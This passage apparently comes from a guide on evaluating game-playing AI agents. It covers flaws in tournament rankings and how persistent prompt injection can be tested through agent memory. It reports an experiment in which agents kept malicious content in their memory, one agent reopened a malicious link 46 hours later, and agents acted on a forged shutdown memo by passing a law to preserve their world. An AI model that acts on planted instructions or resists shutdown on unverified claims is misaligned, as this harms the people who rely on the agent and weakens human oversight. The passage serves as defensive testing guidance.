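An owner might prefer to skip all this and enter the agent in a tournament. The organisers of *MINDGAMES* audited their own rankings and found that this can be a poor test. The errors in 50.3 percent of the final stage's Secret Mafia games (444 of 882) were not spread evenly. Among the three best agents in the small-model division, almost every game included a mistake by someone else:

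| Agent | Games | Games with its own error | Games with another player's error | Games ended by another player's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 | 61 |
| Tungsten | 132 | 10 | 131 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 106 | 0 | 105 | 46 |

More than four in ten of these agents' games ended because another player broke down. These games lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a typical game, which left little time for deception or deduction. The organisers conclude that the ranking mainly reflects which agents survived the others' failures.

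Counting wins that come from an opponent's rule-breaking can make an agent look robust when it isn't. Suppose an agent wins half of its games because an opponent broke a rule, and wins half of the rest, for a win rate of 75 percent. If hostile messages halve its wins in the games that run to the end, the rate falls only to 62.5 percent, which still looks like a good player's record. The same can happen in a test if the attacking model devotes so much of its reply to manipulation that it fails to make a legal move, which gives the target a win.

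A win rate also ignores how much a player wins by. Suppose a skilled seller normally gets 85 for the item that costs it 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If hostile messages push the price down to 75, the seller still earns more than the buyer, 35 against 25. The sale still counts as a win, so the win rate doesn't show that the seller earned 10 less.

Match results can hide an agent's robustness. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that resists an attacker's messages can still lose if the attacker tricks the third player into cooperating and finishes with the highest total.

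The organisers propose two warning signs for other competitions. If more than about 30 percent of games contain an error, and the median breakdown comes before half the game's expected length, a high rank should count as evidence of surviving opponents' failures, not of strategic skill. Secret Mafia shows both signs. Codenames also exceeds the error threshold, but its games broke down later relative to their expected length, and the organisers treat its ranking as a mixture of skill and avoiding errors. They chose the thresholds after seeing results from four games, so they are a rough guide at best.

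They also recommend reporting error-free games separately, along with how often each agent and its opponents forfeited. For a test of hostile messages, the owner should report the full results as well, because some attacks work by causing errors, and leaving out every game with an error would remove those attacks from the data.

### Attacks that take effect later

Even a careful comparison can miss harm that appears only after the game. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) notes that research on prompt injection has mostly studied attacks within the current task. An agent that keeps notes between matches may carry a hostile message into the next match.

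In September 2026, Emergence, a company that builds AI tools for small businesses, published an experiment with eight virtual towns, each with ten AI agents that could talk, use tools, vote and store memories. According to Inc. Russia, a single model ran all the agents in seven of the towns, and the eighth mixed several models. Most of the towns ran for 16 days. Between days four and seven, the researchers sent the agents a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message that appeared to come from another resident, and finally a message with the malicious instructions in its text.

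In all seven towns that lasted long enough to face the attack, agents recognised the danger and warned the others. Some still interacted with the malicious content, and a few saved it in their long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the link again. As Techno-Science points out, a check straight after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over.

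On day ten, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator saying that humans were preparing a law to shut down their world. This was impersonation of authority, and in every town some agents acted before checking it. Inc. Russia reports that within 78 minutes the agents in the Gemini town passed a law to preserve their legacy. Several DeepSeek agents investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false story continued to circulate.

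These results deserve some caution. Emergence ran the study itself and built the towns to expose weaknesses. Each model had only one town to itself, so the differences between models may be chance. The 46-hour delay is a single case, which shows that such a delay is possible but not how often it happens. The warnings are a reason to score an agent by its moves, since an agent can describe an attack correctly and still go along with it.

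A game agent with a memory needs a longer test. One copy plays a hostile game and then ten ordinary ones, keeping its notes throughout. A second copy, which starts with an empty memory, plays an ordinary game and then the same ten. Any difference in the last ten games is delayed harm. If the seller loses 6 in the hostile game and 1 in each later game, the full loss is 16, and a test that stopped after the first game would miss 10 of it. Games that share a memory aren't independent, so the owner should treat each sequence as one observation. Two hundred games in sequences of ten therefore count as 20 observations.

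A quicker check is to search the agent's notes for a number that appeared only in the attacker's messages. A seller that has written down a cost of 20 from those messages is likely to use it again. Wiping the notes after every match would prevent this. The agent can still safely keep a record of fulfilled promises if code writes it from the engine's data.
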